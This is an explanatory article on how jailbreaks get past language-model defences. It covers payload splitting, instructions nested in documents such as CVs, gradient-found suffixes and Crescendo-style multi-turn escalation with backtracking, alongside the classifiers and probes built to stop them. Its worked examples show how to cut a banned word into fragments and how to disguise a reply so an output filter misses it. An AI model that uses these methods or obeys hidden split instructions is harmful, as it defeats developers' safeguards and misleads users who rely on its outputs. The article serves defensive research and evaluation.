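# Payload splitting, nested prompts and gradient-optimised suffixes: how they get past language-model defences

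## How language models are defended, and what counts as a successful attack

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons, and add further checks, such as filters. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. An attacker can split a request into parts, place instructions inside other instructions, or append a string of characters found by a search guided by the model's gradients. Which of these attacks works against a given system depends on how the model receives its text and what text each check can process.

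### One sequence of tokens

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. A refusal is one of many continuations this process can produce, and an attack succeeds when it makes another continuation more probable.

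A conversation usually combines text from several sources. The developer of an application writes system text that sets the assistant's task and limits, the user types messages, and the application may add documents, web pages or tool results. A chat template encodes these inputs as a single token sequence, and the developer has to choose the separators and speaker labels (*PLaMo 2 Technical Report*, 2025). The separators are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse.

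Language models have to learn their defences, which is a weakness. For a 2023 competition described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) wrote a template that told a model to translate a sentence into Spanish, and participants supplied the sentence. They won by writing text that made the model print a harmless fixed phrase instead of translating. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack completely because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation, and he doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection in the same way.

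*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how weak the boundaries are. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for different speakers and trained simple classifiers to identify the marker from a model's internal activations. They then applied these classifiers to a conversation about gardening. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, text in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the same text still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. Style affected the classification more than the markers did, and any user can imitate a style.

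### Four layers of defence

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released GPT-6 Astra, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of misuse. Since a classifier can check either the model's input or its output, it makes sense to count four layers of defence.

The first layer of defence is refusal training. After pretraining, developers train the model further on human preferences, or on feedback from another model, so that a refusal becomes the probable continuation of a harmful request. Within one conversation, this layer has more information than any other, because the model processes the whole context and could in principle refuse any coded or allusive request that it can decode well enough to answer. It has no access to other conversations unless the application supplies them, and the attacker's text influences the same computation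 that has to produce the refusal. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that relied on refusal training alone, with no classifiers around it. Anthropic had filled the set with the strongest attacks it knew, so the figure describes a bad case and not ordinary traffic. Refusal training has improved since early 2025. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

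An input classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that scores the prompt and can stop a request before the main model has written anything. But it has only the request to go on, and it may be unable to interpret text that the main model can. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, give the example of Base64, which encodes any text as letters and digits. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot detect a harmful request written in it. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Following this advice would take more compute, and small classifiers are appealing because they need little to run on every message.

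An output classifier checks the reply, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. The wording of the request matters much less at this stage. If the reply contains plain instructions for making a nerve agent, the classifier can catch them whether the attacker used a story, a very long prompt or a string of gibberish. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the full paper on Anthropic's system, credits the output classifier with mitigating several well-known attacks, including GCG, the gradient-guided search for suffixes. However, an output-only classifier does not read the request, and some replies look harmless without it, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, moved to an exchange classifier that reads the reply together with the input. When the model acts as an agent, sending messages or changing files by itself, a check on the final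 reply cannot undo actions the model has already taken.

With both classifiers in place, the attack success rate in Anthropic's test fell from 86% to 4.4%. Computation increased by 23.7%, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a rise too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Side effects like these limit how strict a classifier can be. In Anthropic's example, a classifier should allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas. A threshold low enough to catch every disguised version of the mustard gas recipe would also block many ordinary chemistry requests.

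The last layer is monitoring across requests. Anthropic suggests looking more closely at users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. OpenAI applies a more conservative refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk and has widened the context it monitors for them. David C recommends that developers log inputs, outputs and tool use, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones leave traces. Only monitoring, of the four layers, can show that a series of harmless-looking requests adds up to a harmful task. Much of it happens after the event, though, so it may end a campaign only after an attack has succeeded. It also depends on linking the requests, which is harder when they have no obvious connection.

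### Who attacks, and with what access

In a jailbreak, the user is normally the attacker and is trying to get past the developer's rules. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's, and the user is often the victim. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the candidate never uses the recruiter's system directly. In direct prompt injection, a user types a message that tries to override the developer's system text.

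Jailbreaks and injections overlap. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a source with more authority, such as the system text. The distinction still matters for defence. A classifier that looks for harmful content will find little to flag in a CV containing an instruction to offer the applicant an interview, because the harm comes from who is giving the instruction.

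Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can inspect. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, which means access to its weights and gradients. Gradients measure how small changes in the input would change the output, so attackers can use them to choose which changes to try. Users of a commercial assistant normally have black-box access, which means they see only the replies. Some researchers use the term grey-box for services that also return token probabilities.

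How much the attacker knows about the defence matters at least as much. A fixed attack is a prompt, or a set of prompts, written earlier, perhaps against a different model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the prompt with knowledge of the defence it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. Against a benchmark's fixed attacks, success rates were as low as 1%. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time, because it wrote injections that presented the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's task, and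 repeating the user's request does not counter that claim.

These results justify considerable suspicion of any defence that its designers tested only on old prompts. However, Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence in isolation and assumed an attacker with substantial computing power, so the results do not show how a complete system would fare.

### Why refusal training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation, which describes two ways safety training can fail. They call the first competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict.

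Suppose a developer has trained a bookshop's assistant never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user asks for the ending and tells the assistant to begin its reply with a cheerful sentence of agreement. That sentence is harmless, so instruction-following training favours writing it. Once the model has written it, a refusal is improbable, because people in the model's training text who have just cheerfully agreed tend to go on to answer.

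Wei and colleagues call the other failure mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its refusals do not cover. Suppose the same user encodes the request for the ending in Base64. The model learned enough Base64 in pretraining to interpret it, but its safety training contained only questions in plain prose, so it answers instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues also classify payload splitting, in which the attacker cuts sensitive words into pieces, as mismatched generalisation.

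They tested both ideas on the models of 2023 with 32 harmful requests. When told to begin its reply with a particular agreeable opening, GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 22% of the requests. When the required opening was just "Hello!", it did so for 6%, so the content of the opening mattered, as the theory predicts. A Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 but on only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the question. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but for each of the 32 requests at least one of the 28 attacks worked on it.

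Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for this explanation was indirect, because they could not inspect how the companies had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two failures as a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for jailbreaks as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalisation and proposes that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training.

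Recent results also suggest that the mismatch can shrink. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's high refusal rates to new robustness training, and half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but if the rates are right, refusals can generalise at least some way beyond the attacks a developer has already collected. The tests provide less evidence about competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues traced to the aims of training rather than its coverage.

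### Attack success rate

Most of the evidence on jailbreaks comes as an attack success rate, or ASR. For a set S of test requests, and a judge J that decides whether each reply counts as a success for the attacker:

ASR = (number of requests in S on which J rules that the attack succeeded) ÷ (number of requests in S)

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, treats every attack success rate as a joint property of the model, the attack, the defence, the requests and the judge. If two experiments differ in any of these, their rates are not directly comparable.

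The choice of which prompts are counted can greatly affect an attack's reported success rate. In the competition that Schulhoff and colleagues ran, 83.2% of formally submitted prompts succeeded, compared with 7.7% of those tried on the practice page.

A rule, another model or a person may judge whether an attack succeeded, and researchers disagree about which to trust. They also use different standards for success. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply, even if it was inaccurate. Cunningham and colleagues required a reply to meet at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's reply. Anthropic's public test of its classifiers in February 2025 shows how much the number of successes depends on the definition. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got an answer to at least one of its eight forbidden questions. Four of them got answers to all eight, but only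 one did so with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across the questions.

A low attack success rate does not necessarily mean that a model is safe, because rewriting a request can make it too convoluted for the model to understand. Among five smaller models that Hong and colleagues ran themselves, the attacks turned a harmful reply into a harmless one in 20.3% of cases, compared with 4.2% for six commercially hosted models. Some of the smaller models' apparent robustness probably came from failing to understand the requests.

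An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5%, for example, the chance would be 64% after 20 tries and more than 99% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and some requests are harder than others, but more attempts still raise the chance of success. In its tests with adaptive attackers, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful against an attacker allowed n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections. That figure is an average per query, so it does not give the chance that the model withstands repeated attempts.

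The payload is the part of an input that carries the request a defence should stop. The three families of attack differ in what they do with the payload and in which layer of defence they strain most.

| Family | What the attacker changes | Access needed | Layer it is mainly aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the request | How the payload is spread: over fragments of one prompt, over the turns of a conversation, or over separate requests | Black-box | Input classifier and refusal training; monitoring, when the requests are separate |
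| Nesting instructions | The setting of the payload: a story, a coding exercise, or a document that the model will read | Black-box, or a way to place text where the model will read it | Refusal training, and the model's separation of trusted from untrusted text |
| Adversarial suffix | A string of tokens after the payload, which itself stays as it was | White-box to run the gradient search; black-box to try the result on another model | Refusal training |

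## Payload splitting within a single prompt

In payload splitting, an attacker splits a request into fragments within one prompt and asks the model to join them. *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023) took the idea from computer security, where hackers break a malicious program into pieces that antivirus software does not recognise.

Kang and colleagues started from the idea that a model that follows instructions well can behave like a computer running a program. A user can tell ChatGPT that one letter stands for "Write a Twitter thread" and another for "on inflation", then ask it to join the two and answer the result, and ChatGPT writes the thread. The researchers identified four such abilities: storing text under a name, joining pieces of text, following steps in order, and choosing between steps according to a condition. All four are useful in ordinary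 work, so a developer cannot simply train them away. The researchers compare the attack to return-oriented programming, in which a hacker chains together instructions already in a computer's memory instead of adding new code.

Kang and colleagues treat misspelling and encoding as a separate attack from payload splitting, which they call obfuscation. An attacker who misspells a sensitive word, or writes it in Base64, changes the word but leaves it in one place. A spelling corrector or decoder can restore it without considering the rest of the message. In payload splitting, each fragment is in plain, correctly spelled text, and to recover the request, software must work out which fragments go together and in what order. The two attacks overlap when someone cuts a single word in half, since half a word can look like a misspelling.

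Later papers use the term more loosely. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) defines payload splitting as spreading an attack across several prompts that a final prompt combines. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) extends it to fragments in several documents. The difference affects which defences can work. A filter that checks one message or document at a time at least has all the fragments when they arrive together, but not when they are spread across several.

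### How fragments get past a filter

A filter scores the text it receives, but the model can assemble new text from the pieces and act on that. Suppose parents planning a surprise cake want the family's baking assistant never to discuss marzipan. A filter scores each passage of a message from 0 to 1 and blocks the message if any passage scores above 0.5. The scores below are invented.

| Text | Invented score |
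|---|---|
| "How do I make marzipan?" | 0.97 |
| "marzi" | 0.12 |
| "pan" | 0.04 |
| A request to join the two pieces and explain how to make the result | 0.08 |
| "How do I make almond biscuits?" | 0.30 |

The filter blocks the direct question. If a child sends the two halves of the word and the request to join them, the highest score is 0.12 and the message passes. The model then joins the halves and has the same question in front of it that the filter would have blocked. In general, if f is the filter's score, τ is the threshold and x₁ to xₙ are the fragments, the attack works when

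max f(xᵢ) < τ < f(x₁x₂…xₙ)

where x₁x₂…xₙ is the text that results from joining the fragments.

The parents could lower the threshold to 0.1, which would catch "marzi", but the filter would then block the question about almond biscuits too. The child could also cut the word into smaller pieces with lower scores.

A keyword list is the simplest filter of this kind, scoring a banned word 1 and everything else 0. Adding "marzi" to the list helps only until someone cuts the word elsewhere. An eight-letter word has seven places to cut, so there are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 ways to divide it, and a list that covered them all would have to ban single letters. Classifiers that process a long text one passage at a time have a similar weakness if the fragments fall in different passages.

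A classifier that processes the whole message has a better chance of catching a split payload, because it receives all the fragments along with the request to join them. A message that names scraps of text and asks for them to be combined is unusual enough for a classifier to learn to recognise. The classifier still has to do some of the work that the model does. Kang and colleagues make a stronger version of this point, citing the computer science result that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do without running it. They infer that input filters are limited in what they can stop unless the provider runs the model first. This is an analogy, not a proof, because a model's inputs and replies have a maximum length and a filter can block a suspicious message without predicting the exact reply. It still supports Wei and colleagues' conclusion that a filter needs to be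 as sophisticated as the model it protects.

The output classifier and refusal training could still stop the attack. A straightforward reply contains the word "marzipan" in one piece no matter how the child asked, so the child would also have to get the model to disguise its reply. In principle, payload splitting should defeat only the input filter. Whether it defeats the other layers depends on how well the developer has trained the model and the output classifier.

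### Early tests

Kang and colleagues tested their attacks on OpenAI's models and reported them to the company in January 2023. They chose five malicious uses (hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product endorsements) and wrote five scenarios for each. They counted an attack as successful if it triggered neither OpenAI's input filter nor its output filter and the model did not give a useless reply, such as a refusal.

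OpenAI's defences let through 13 of the 25 scenarios without any attack, including every scam and every fake endorsement. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may not have considered those uses malicious. Payload splitting succeeded in 11 of the remaining 12 scenarios, which is the 92% the paper reports. Misspellings and fictional settings each succeeded in all 12. Combining attacks could also help. In one example, the input filter caught a request with a misspelling and another split into fragments, but neither filter caught a request that combined the two.

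Twelve cases are too few to give a precise success rate, and the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, taking up to nine tries for each. The results show that an informed person could get past OpenAI's defences without much effort, but they don't measure how often a typical attempt would work. OpenAI later blocked many of the prompts, although modified versions still worked when the paper came out.

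HackAPrompt, the 2023 competition run by Schulhoff and colleagues, was much larger. About 2,800 people wrote more than 600,000 prompts for GPT-3, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and FlanT5-XXL, which the organisers could run on their own computers. The Spanish translation task was the first of ten challenges, each built on a different application's instructions. Entrants had to make the model output either the fixed phrase or a hidden key, so software could check the results. The prizes totalled $37,500. Shorter prompts scored higher, and successes against ChatGPT earned double points.

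Some challenges barred participants from typing words in the phrase that the model had to print. Payload splitting gets around this restriction. In their catalogue of 29 techniques, Schulhoff and colleagues also describe a related technique, in which the user supplies the start of a word and asks the model to predict the rest. The missing letters never appear in the input, so even a filter that joined every fragment correctly would not find the word. They list making one model write an instruction for a second model as a separate technique.

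One challenge used splitting as a defence by putting a backslash before every character the participant typed. This broke words into single letters and made instructions hard for the model to follow. Participants got around it by writing in Chinese, in which a single character can carry a unit of meaning.

Participants solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days. Nobody solved the last one, which allowed only emojis. Success rates on the practice page were similar for all three models, but these rates combine every technique, so the rate for payload splitting can't be separated out. The organisers used GPT-4 to sort a sample of 1,000 prompts by technique, but GPT-4's labels matched the organisers' own only about 75% of the time. The competition also provides little evidence about refusal training, because the target phrase was harmless, so models had no reason to refuse to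 print it.

When Schulhoff and colleagues tried successful prompts on Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4, some worked, but not consistently. Prompts that had succeeded against ChatGPT often failed against a newer version, probably because OpenAI had been working to block them.

### Fragments scattered through documents

An attacker can also hide fragments of a prompt in a document that someone else will give to a model. OWASP, which publishes lists of common security risks, gives an example in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. A job applicant uploads a CV containing a malicious prompt split into several parts. The model evaluating the CV combines the parts and recommends the applicant, regardless of the experience listed in the CV. According to *Agentic AI Security*, the weakness is in the step where a screening system joins or summarises text from different places. A check on any one section may find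 nothing, because the instruction is complete only once the model combines the sections.

OWASP's example is hypothetical, and the best evidence about real CVs suggests that applicants mostly do something simpler. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a company that makes recruitment software. Their detector found hidden text meant to influence screening in 2,030 of them, or about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text contained no instructions, only material such as extra skills in white letters on a white page. Some applicants were already doing this in 2019, before screening with language models became common, presumably to influence keyword searches. If explicit instructions are this rare, split instructions are probably rarer still.

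The study is still useful for judging defences because a hidden list of skills, like a fragment of a split prompt, looks like an ordinary part of a CV when read as plain text. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but more than 99% of its alerts were false alarms.

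Their own detectors look for text that software can extract from the file but a person cannot see on the page. This test does not depend on meaning, so it could also help detect hidden fragments, but not fragments in plain view. One version checks properties such as font size and colour and sends only suspicious excerpts to a language model. It costs about $0.0001 per CV, and 86.1% of its alerts are correct. The other gives a model the full text and an image of every page, and 92.7% of its alerts are correct, but it costs 134 times as much and takes about 25 seconds per CV instead of 1.35. The comparison with the general-purpose detectors is biased towards the new ones, because the 100 test cases were all CVs that both new detectors had already flagged.

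A different approach is to keep the CVs away from the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a system in which the model turns the recruiter's request into search queries, which the system uses to find the best-matching CVs. Since the model never processes the CVs, it cannot join fragments hidden in them. Hidden keywords might still improve a candidate's ranking. If the recruiter wants a summary of the best candidates, a model has to process their CVs, and an injection can affect the summary.

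An injection found in a CV may not have worked, especially if it is split, because a split injection does nothing unless the model combines the parts. *ResumeShield* (2026), an open benchmark with nine ways of concealing text, therefore counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome.

### Reconstruction attacks and exchange classifiers

The most detailed tests of a defence against payload splitting come from Anthropic. Its first Constitutional Classifiers checked the input and the output separately, so each had only half of the evidence. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, fragments scattered through harmless material got past the input classifier, and a disguised reply could then get past the output classifier. In the marzipan example, the child might ask the model to call marzipan "the clay" in its reply. The output classifier would find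 instructions for making clay, which only someone who had also read the question would understand.

Attacks like these make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker therefore has less reason to trust the answers. The gap between the two results still worried the researchers, because it suggests that someone could design an attack that lowers accuracy less.

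Anthropic's solution was the exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone and then, as the model writes, checks each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. This helps with split payloads because the model often has to reassemble the fragments in its reply, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its classifiers to catch. It also makes it harder for attackers to find a disguise that works, since the classifier has access to the text that explains the disguise.

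To compare systems, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for getting past the classifiers. The testers had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained more than five answers detailed enough to pass their marking scheme. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 obtained answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

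The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair, so Anthropic looked for ways to reduce this. It first put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the larger one. The small classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious, about 10%, to the large one. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that Anthropic applies to the protected model's own internal activations:

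p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is a list of the model's activations at a given token, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed the activations to write its reply, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. It may also suit split payloads particularly well, because it uses the activations of the model that is joining the fragments, whereas an external classifier has to infer their combined meaning separately.

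Anthropic labels whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but an exchange can begin harmlessly and become harmful later, which matters for split payloads. A standard training method would push the probe to give the harmless opening a middling score. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens at which the probe was most confident of harm, so that it could score an opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to stop one odd token from setting off an alarm.

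When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger exchange classifier checks the exchange too. The system then combines their raw scores, before conversion to probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with an external classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, adding the probe reduced successful attacks more than adding a second external classifier did.

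The table shows the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. The computation figures cover only the classifiers, with the old system set at 100.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Computation | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
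| Small, then large exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first classifiers. Anthropic also recorded what the system would have refused during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate was 0.05%, compared with the 0.38% it reported for the first classifiers. However, its newer version of the first design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

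The evidence on robustness is weaker because it rests on so few successful attacks. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. At the old system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the protected model between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the protected model makes little difference, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

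No tester found a strategy that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions from either of the last two systems. But experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, did find universal jailbreaks for the system with a small and a large exchange classifier, so a reward programme can miss attacks that a determined group would find. Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

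Anthropic trained these classifiers to detect help with weapons, not injections such as a split instruction in a CV. An exchange classifier also sees only the conversation it is checking, so it cannot link the parts of a task that someone divides among separate conversations.

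## Attacks that escalate over several turns

In multi-turn escalation, an attacker moves a conversation towards a request that the model would normally refuse, using steps that build on the model's replies. The best-known example is Crescendo. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

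In a Crescendo attack, the attacker's messages can all be ordinary questions, because the model writes the sensitive material itself. A filter therefore has no fragments to reassemble, unlike in payload splitting.

### How Crescendo works

A Crescendo conversation begins with a general question related to the attacker's goal. The model's answer usually mentions something closer to the goal, and the attacker asks about that next, often referring to it only by a pronoun. Later messages narrow the subject or ask the model to rewrite its last reply in another form, until the model produces something it would have refused to write if asked directly. When the model refuses, the attacker deletes or edits the last message and tries a different one, so the refusal does not stay in the conversation. Russinovich and colleagues call this backtracking.

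An input classifier that checks one message at a time will find little to flag, but an output classifier can still catch the final reply. When the researchers tried Crescendo by hand on Google's Gemini Pro, the model complied with all ten test requests, but a filter blocked its output for two of them.

Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendo with ten requests on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, making up to four attempts at each. It worked in 69 of the 70 combinations of request and model, including the two that Google's filter blocked. They then built a tool that uses GPT-4 to write the attacker's messages, and ran it ten times on each of 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. At least one of the ten runs succeeded for 98% of the requests with GPT-4 and for all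 of them with Gemini Pro. The best of four other automated attacks succeeded in 40% of runs against GPT-4 and 42.4% against Gemini Pro. GPT-4 also judged the results, but it sometimes recognised that a reply fulfilled the request and still failed to label it a success, so the researchers added a second check.

Developers have since replaced these models, and at least some newer ones resist Crescendo better. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that, under identical conditions, the attack succeeded on 67.3% of requests with GPT-4o but only 18.3% with GPT-5.

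Attacking over several turns gives an attacker three advantages that are easy to confuse. The model's replies accumulate as context, which can make a later request look like a natural continuation. The attacker also learns from replies and refusals what to try next, and gets another attempt with every extra turn or new conversation. The choice of defence depends on which advantage matters most. A defence against accumulated context has to process the whole conversation, whereas a limit on retries would mainly reduce feedback and attempts.

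### Accumulated context

Russinovich and colleagues tested the effect of context on the mild task of getting Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to write a paragraph containing a swear word. Over three turns, they asked about the history of English swearing, asked about the history of the word, and requested a paragraph containing the word, which they called only "it". The model usually began refusals with "I" and compliant replies with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of these openings to estimate how likely it was to comply.

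| Messages sent | Estimated chance that the model complies with the last one |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of swearing, history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, request for a paragraph | 17.3% |
| History of swearing, history of the word, request for a paragraph | 99.9% |
| The same three messages, but the request names the word | Under 1% |

The opening question is unobjectionable, but including it raised the chance of success from 17.3% to 99.9%. The researchers also gave the model its previous reply one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance generally rose as the text grew, except where a sentence noted that the word was controversial. It still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence, so the effect did not depend on any one sentence. This is strong evidence that context matters, but it comes from one model and one mild task,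 and the first word of a reply only roughly predicts the rest.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, pasted entire Crescendo conversations into single user messages, and the attacks generally still worked. This is not a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's side of the conversation, but it suggests that the content of the earlier replies matters more than the markers showing who wrote them. That fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely heavily on style to identify a speaker.

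An attack may also need less context than it accumulates. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful attacks, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the remaining ones in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. They define the effective horizon, H, as the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original result:

H = min{k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε}

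Here v is the judge's score for the original attack, ṽₖ is the score when the attacker sends only the last k messages, and ε is the largest drop in score that the researchers accept. In attacks of three to five turns, the effective horizon averaged 50–60% of the original length. In a larger test, it averaged 51% across 111 successful five-turn attacks.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, found a similar proportion with a different method. They removed one earlier turn at a time from successful attacks and had the model write its last reply again. The attack then failed in 47.1% of cases.

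Both results are approximate because a model can reply differently to the same conversation. The effective horizon is the shortest length that works, so a lucky success with a short version makes the attack seem to need less context than it does. Removing one turn at a time can also mislead if two turns do the same job. The attack can still succeed when either one is removed, so both look unnecessary even though it needs one of them.

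Earlier messages may also have helped the attacker by showing how the model responded, which neither method measures. The last three messages of a five-turn attack may work without the first two, but the attacker may have needed the model's replies to those two to write the rest.

Too much context can make an attack less effective. Wei, Lee and Erichson gave failed attacks five more turns using X-Teaming, in which several language models plan and write the messages. Continuing from the end of the failed conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six models. Going back to the most successful point raised it by 10.5 points when they kept all the earlier messages and by 17.4 points when they kept only as many as the attack needed. But finding the shorter version takes extra queries, so part of its advantage may come from the additional attempts.

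### Feedback from replies and refusals

Backtracking lets an attacker learn from a refusal without leaving it in the context. Russinovich and colleagues tested its value by limiting how often their tool could backtrack against GPT-4. Without backtracking, a request for political misinformation still succeeded in every run, but a request for an extremist manifesto became difficult. Allowing 20 turns instead of 10 only partly made up for the loss.

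This feedback is also more useful against some models than others. In He and colleagues' experiments, refusals stayed in the conversation. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, could recover from an early refusal, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. An attacker who can't delete messages therefore risks more by asking too directly at the start.

Ordinary replies may give an attacker more useful feedback than refusals do. *MT-JailBench* divides attacks into interchangeable components, including ones that write the next message, rewrite unsuccessful messages, and decide when to retry or start again. It then replaces Crescendo's components one at a time with their equivalents from other attacks. Changing the component that writes the next message had the largest effect, and Crescendo's own version worked best. Changing how the attack rewrites messages or decides when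 to retry had more moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message in response to the conversation so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. The paper suggests that this responsiveness may explain the difference, although the components also differ in other ways.

An attacker can also learn from earlier conversations. He et al. trained a small model to write attacks, rewarding it when a conversation ended in a harmful reply and giving more credit to the turns that contributed most. With one attempt per request, the model succeeded 87.1% of the time on average against three open-weight models, compared with 28.7% for Crescendo. The same classifier supplied the training rewards and judged these tests, so the attack model may have learned to satisfy that classifier in particular, but it still outperformed the other attacks under two different judges.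 Within five attempts, it succeeded on 96.7% of requests with GPT-4o and 93.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which it had trained against.

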